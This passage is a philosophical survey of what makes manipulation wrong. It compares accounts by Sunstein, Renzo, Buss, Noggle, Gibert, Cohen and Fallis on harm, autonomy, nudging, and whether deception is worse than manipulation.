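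The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a right against manipulation in a 2025 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he applies it to AI, deepfakes, nudges, social pressure and what he calls sludge. Sludge means deliberately making something harder than necessary to discourage people from doing it. A typical example is a cancellation process with needless screens.

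In an earlier article, *Manipulation As Theft*, Sunstein compared manipulators who take people's money to thieves. He warned that a general legal right could be too vague and too broad, and suggested that lawmakers begin by prohibiting particular practices. The Digital Fairness Act would combine the two approaches. A company could check its website against the list of prohibited designs, but courts would still have to decide which other designs manipulate consumers.

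## What is wrong with manipulation, and whether deception is worse

A manipulator can obtain valid consent and still do something wrong. Mandava and Millum think that if Peter tricks John into paying for dinner, John consents to pay, but Peter treats him badly. Philosophers who agree about cases like this give very different reasons.

Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary case in which an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Most people would say he was right to do it, but they might disagree about whether he has anything to regret. If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, it always counts against an action, even when something more important outweighs it, so he should have preferred any honest method that worked equally well. If there is only a presumption against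 manipulation, the circumstances may cancel that presumption completely, and he then had no reason to look for an honest method. Marcia Baron has defended a view that combines these ideas. On her view, nothing is wrong with a feint in football or a play that works on the audience's emotions, but where the presumption does hold, manipulation counts against an action and can still be outweighed.

### Harm

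Manipulation often harms people. It cost the members of the New England gyms hundreds of dollars, and within a relationship it can lead to subordination and abuse. Harm surely makes manipulation worse, but it cannot fully explain why manipulation is wrong. People also object to manipulation that does them good, and showing that a nudge helps people does not end the argument about whether it wrongs them.

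Someone who judges actions by how well people's lives go can reply that even well-meant manipulation is risky. *Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) argues that people usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so a manipulator tends to replace a well-informed choice with a badly informed one. That is a good reason for a general rule against manipulation, but it is weaker where outsiders know better. Gym members, for instance, seem to overestimate how often they will go, so a gym could probably predict a typical new member's attendance better than she could. The argument also does not explain what is wrong with manipulation when the manipulator judges correctly and the target gains. For those cases, Sunstein relies on a second argument, that manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy.

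### Lost autonomy

Autonomy is, roughly, a person's ability to run her life by her own choices. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* treats the threat to autonomy as the main harm of online manipulation. In 2005 the philosopher Sarah Buss denied that autonomy has much to do with what makes manipulation wrong. She argued that manipulators do not take away people's ability to choose, and usually count on them to choose for themselves. She also argued that an autonomous person would not want to be free of all manipulation, since much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example was courtship, which often involves much manipulation and may require it.

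Renzo (2021), in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, illustrates the first argument with two cases. In one, Al dislikes Clint, so he gives Bianca overwhelming but misleading evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb, and she concludes that she has a duty to kill him. In the other, an optical illusion caused by odd lighting gives her equally strong evidence. Bianca weighs the evidence and decides in the same way in both cases. If her decision is still her own when the illusion misleads her, it is hard to see why it would not be her own when Al does.

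Defenders of the autonomy explanation can answer that autonomy includes being able to achieve one's aims as well as being able to choose. Bianca wants to protect innocent people, and her false belief leads her to attack one. The illusion also reduces her autonomy in this sense, but only Al can wrong her by reducing it, just as a person who pushes someone downstairs wrongs him and a slippery step does not. Defenders can reply to the courtship example that manipulation is not wrongful if an autonomous person would welcome it.

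Those who think manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy also have to account for manipulation that increases autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into staying away, and so helps her carry out her own decision. The friend may well have acted rightly, but it would have been better to find another way. One explanation is that the friend briefly reduced the woman's autonomy while increasing it overall. That will not satisfy anyone who thinks it is wrong to undermine a person's autonomy even to give her more of it later.

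Renzo accepts that Bianca decides for herself but argues that Al still wrongs her. He supports this by pointing out that Al owes her something as a result, whereas nobody would owe her anything for an optical illusion. If Clint could save himself by killing either Al or Bianca, Renzo thinks Clint should kill Al, because Al has a duty to shield Bianca from the consequences of what he did to her. In milder cases, someone who manipulates a woman into buying a needlessly expensive insurance policy owes her the extra cost, and someone who manipulates her into becoming estranged from her family should help to reconcile them.

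But Al fakes evidence, so we may learn more from the bomb case about deception than about manipulation in general. The insurance case is better because a salesman could sell the policy by wearing the customer down, without giving her any false belief, and he would still seem to owe her the difference.

### Turning a person's reasoning against her

In 1995 Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal ...", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it works. Many philosophers connect this with Kant's principle that people should not treat one another merely as means. But it is hard to say what respecting a reasoning person requires. If it requires using only argument, then a father whose son has hit another child would fail to respect his son by asking him to imagine how that child felt.

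Renzo avoids this difficulty in a 2025 article that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses at length. On his view, the manipulator uses the target's ability to reason for his own ends, rather than treating her as a thing that cannot reason. Hitting someone on the head would also stop her from acting on her reasons, but it is not manipulation, because it makes no use of her reasoning. In Renzo's earlier example, Tom Sawyer's friends decide for themselves to spend the afternoon painting a fence, because Tom pretends to enjoy it. Similarly, trying harder to do the right thing makes Bianca more certain to do what Al wants. Buss took the fact that targets make their own choices as a sign that manipulation does little damage to autonomy, but Renzo thinks this same fact makes manipulation such a thorough way of using someone.

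The friend of the woman with the abusive partner seems to be a counterexample, since the friend serves the woman's ends rather than her own. Renzo replies that the friend still imposes an end, namely that the woman get what she wants, without leaving her free to decide whether or how to pursue it. This reply is convincing if the target has not asked for help. But the patient who asked his surgeon for encouraging words had already decided how to pursue his goal, so the surgeon imposed nothing on him.

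Pressure is harder to fit into this account. A mother who buys her nagging son a phone to get some peace may be responding sensibly to a reason he has created. In 2021 Renzo set aside influences that work by changing the target's circumstances, such as soldiers placing civilians in front of themselves so that the enemy has a reason not to shoot. If nagging belongs in that group, his account does not explain what is wrong with it.

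It also matters which reasons count. A woman who makes her brother feel guilty until he visits a lonely aunt may interfere with his pursuit of his own interests while helping him do his duty. Renzo allows that people can manipulate others into doing the right thing. In one of his examples, someone persuades a colleague to support anti-discrimination policies, but the colleague's only reason is that it will impress their boss. He does what he has reason to do, but for the wrong reason.

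### Mistakes and rights

On Noggle's Mistake Account, manipulation is bad simply because mistakes are bad. Cohen questions whether mistakes are bad in a way that explains what is wrong with manipulation. Someone who misreads a timetable and misses a train will probably feel foolish. If a rival tricked him into missing it, he is likely to feel violated, although the mistake and the lost time are the same.

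Noggle could answer that causing something bad on purpose, such as a broken leg, is different from its merely happening. But breaking someone's leg wrongs him because he has a right that others not injure him. The answer therefore seems to explain why manipulation is wrong by appealing to a right not to be led into mistakes, rather than to the badness of the mistakes.

Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is wrong only because the manipulator infringes some other right, such as a right against interference, and that the manipulation itself adds no further wrong. She rejects the common view that manipulation is wrong because of what it does to the target's reasoning. She thinks that view picks out the wrong cases and depends on a mistaken idea about autonomy. On her account, a company that hides a subscription in an order page wrongs its customers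 by taking money they never agreed to pay, and the design of the page is merely how it does so.

This explanation is harder to apply to the mother who makes her daughter feel guilty about a minor decision, because it is not obvious which right she infringes. One could say that the daughter has a right not to feel guilty without cause, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the view becomes ad hoc without independent reason to believe in the rights it uses. Gibert could reply that the mother is merely unkind. Patricia Greenspan suggested in 2003 that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. That would explain why a doctor owes a patient more openness than one poker player owes another. In the daughter's case, though, the relevant term would presumably be that mothers should not manipulate their daughters, which is what needed explaining.

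Renzo criticised Gibert's view in another article in 2025. Renzo's own account does not need a separate right, because it treats misusing the target's reasoning as wrong in itself. He would still have to show that the guilt trip misuses the daughter's reasoning rather than simply giving her a sensible reason to want a quiet life.

### Nudging people for their own good

These explanations differ on nudges that exploit a bias to help someone. Suppose the surgeon who quotes the 90% survival rate has a patient who needs the operation, and a cafeteria manager puts salads at eye level so that customers will eat better. If both are right about what is good for people, neither does harm. On Noggle's account, the objection to the manager is that his customers choose their lunch by its height on the shelf, which is a small mistake with a good result. On Renzo's account, the surgeon wrongs her patient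 if she uses the wording to bypass his weighing of the risks, but not if it calms a fear that kept him from weighing them.

Gibert's view separates the two cases most sharply. The surgeon may infringe the patient's right to decide what happens to his body by steering him into agreement, whereas the customer has no right to find cake at eye level. The surgeon does seem more blameworthy than the manager.

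Defenders of nudges often point out that some influence is unavoidable. A surgeon has to give one figure first, and a manager has to put something at eye level. The usual reply is that this does not by itself excuse deliberate influence. Passengers on a crowded underground train inevitably bump into each other, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately knocks his rival out of the door. That man meant harm, but a kinder motive would not be enough to excuse him. If he blocked a stranger's way until the train had left the stop for her favourite bakery, for the good of her health, she would still have a complaint.

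Whether influence can be avoided does make some difference. A passenger can try not to bump anyone, but the manager cannot avoid influencing customers. If he arranged the dishes at random, people would still take whatever was at eye level, and some would eat worse lunches. He can choose only the aim, and helping customers eat well is a better aim than selling off yesterday's pies. The surgeon has more options, since she can give both figures or ask the patient how he would like to hear them.

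In *Manipulation in politics and public policy* (2024), Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" for measuring how manipulative an influence is, in which we imagine the influencer explaining what he is doing. They discuss nudges in particular. A manager who puts healthy food first could post a sign saying that people tend to take what they see first and that he hopes they will eat well. Few customers would mind, and those who wanted cake could look for it. A manager who put the most expensive dishes first might not want to tell customers why.

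Even an honest nudger may be wrong about what is good for people. Nutrition labels give only accurate information, but they may lead shoppers to choose food for their health instead of its taste, and some people would not consider that an improvement. Sarah Skwire made a related complaint about *Phishing for Phools*, arguing that Akerlof and Shiller were too ready to blame manipulation for choices they considered foolish, and that this showed "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer". Some philosophers accept that certain nudges are manipulative and defend them anyway, as Sunstein has done, but they then need to be confident that the choices they are correcting are mistakes.

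### Whether deception is worse

In 2018 Cohen argued that deceiving someone is normally worse than manipulating her into a false belief. People have a negative duty not to communicate falsehoods, but a duty to make sure that others reason well about what they hear would be a positive duty to help them. Positive duties are weaker than negative ones, and often there is no duty to help at all. On this view, the shopkeeper who misleads customers by advertising a cash discount does less wrong than one who lies about his prices.

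Cohen admits that others have abused this kind of argument. In what he calls the Augustinian-Kantian tradition, only lying breaks a negative duty, and someone who misleads with a true statement merely fails to save the listener from a mistake. Cohen rejects this because people rely on what a remark implies as much as on what it states.

A similar reply applies to his own argument. The shopkeeper chose the wording of his sign so that customers would misread it, which is more than failing to correct them. A duty not to set out to spoil someone's judgement is as negative as a duty not to lie, because a person can fulfil either by leaving others alone. Someone who notices a donor overlooking a pre-ticked box may have only a weak duty to point it out, but the negative duty applies to the campaign that ticked the box.

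Cohen also argues from everyday life, where people smile to put others at ease, keep their thoughts to themselves and wait for a good moment to ask a favour. He counts all this as manipulation, and thinks a person who never did any of it would be helpless and socially intolerable. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, he also argues that manipulation is not even pro tanto wrong, since neither deception nor exploitation nor disrespect for autonomy is present in every case. Baron does not go that far, but she agrees that harmless manipulation is closer to ordinary good behaviour than harmless deception is.

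These examples show only that the mildest manipulation is milder than most lies, not that manipulating a person into a particular false belief is less wrong than lying to get her to believe the same thing. Some deception is innocent too. People bluff at poker and plan surprise parties, and Renzo points out that the laws of war allow armies to send misleading radio messages and build dummy installations, though not to pretend to surrender.

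Fallis objects that Cohen's ranking would excuse too much, because it would make a lot of what misleads people on the internet a moral improvement on old-fashioned deception. Suppose a company stops falsely claiming that its pills are the strongest on the market, and instead uses automated testing to find a colour, a name and a tune that leave just as many customers believing it. That hardly seems like progress. The new advertisement produces the same false belief in the same number of people, so Cohen could not defend the ranking here by saying that it compares methods, other things being equal, and that misleading millions of people is worse than telling one of them a lie. Fallis's own evidence-based definition of deception does not support the claim that deception is worse.

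Cohen's ranking has some merit even here. People learn most of what they know from statements they cannot check, so a company that prints a false label also weakens everyone's reason to trust labels. Nobody depends on the colour of pills in the same way. But a customer who discovers a lie knows whom to blame and what to stop believing, while one who discovers only that blue makes pills seem stronger to her may think the mistake was her own.

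Changing someone's values can be worse than lying to her because the truth may not undo it. If the casino had lied to the chess player about the odds, learning the real ones would probably bring her back, but it would not if the casino had made her love slot machines for their own sake. Renzo draws a similar contrast in war. A soldier who attacks a hospital because the enemy has tricked him into thinking it is a weapons factory will presumably be horrified when he finds out. But if commanders have brainwashed a child soldier into thinking that the members of some minority have no moral worth, he will not be troubled to learn that the building he attacked was full of them. Renzo classes this as a change of values, though one might say that the child also has a false belief, about morality. Either way, correcting the facts would not help.

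Lasting self-doubt is similar. The husband in *Gas Light* leaves his wife less able to notice his next lie, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that gaslighting may make people more vulnerable to further manipulation. Gaslighting usually also involves deception, so it does not show that manipulation alone is worse than deception. But the husband harms his wife more by making her doubt herself than by giving her false beliefs about the lamps.

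Lies can also do lasting damage. A man who hides a second family from his wife for thirty years wrongs her far more than a mother wrongs her daughter by making her feel guilty about a weekend. Cohen claims only that deception is normally worse, which could be true if most manipulation is as trivial as he thinks. In serious cases, the severity of the wrong seems to depend more on how much of the target's life the influence affects and whether she can recover from it than on whether anyone told her something false.
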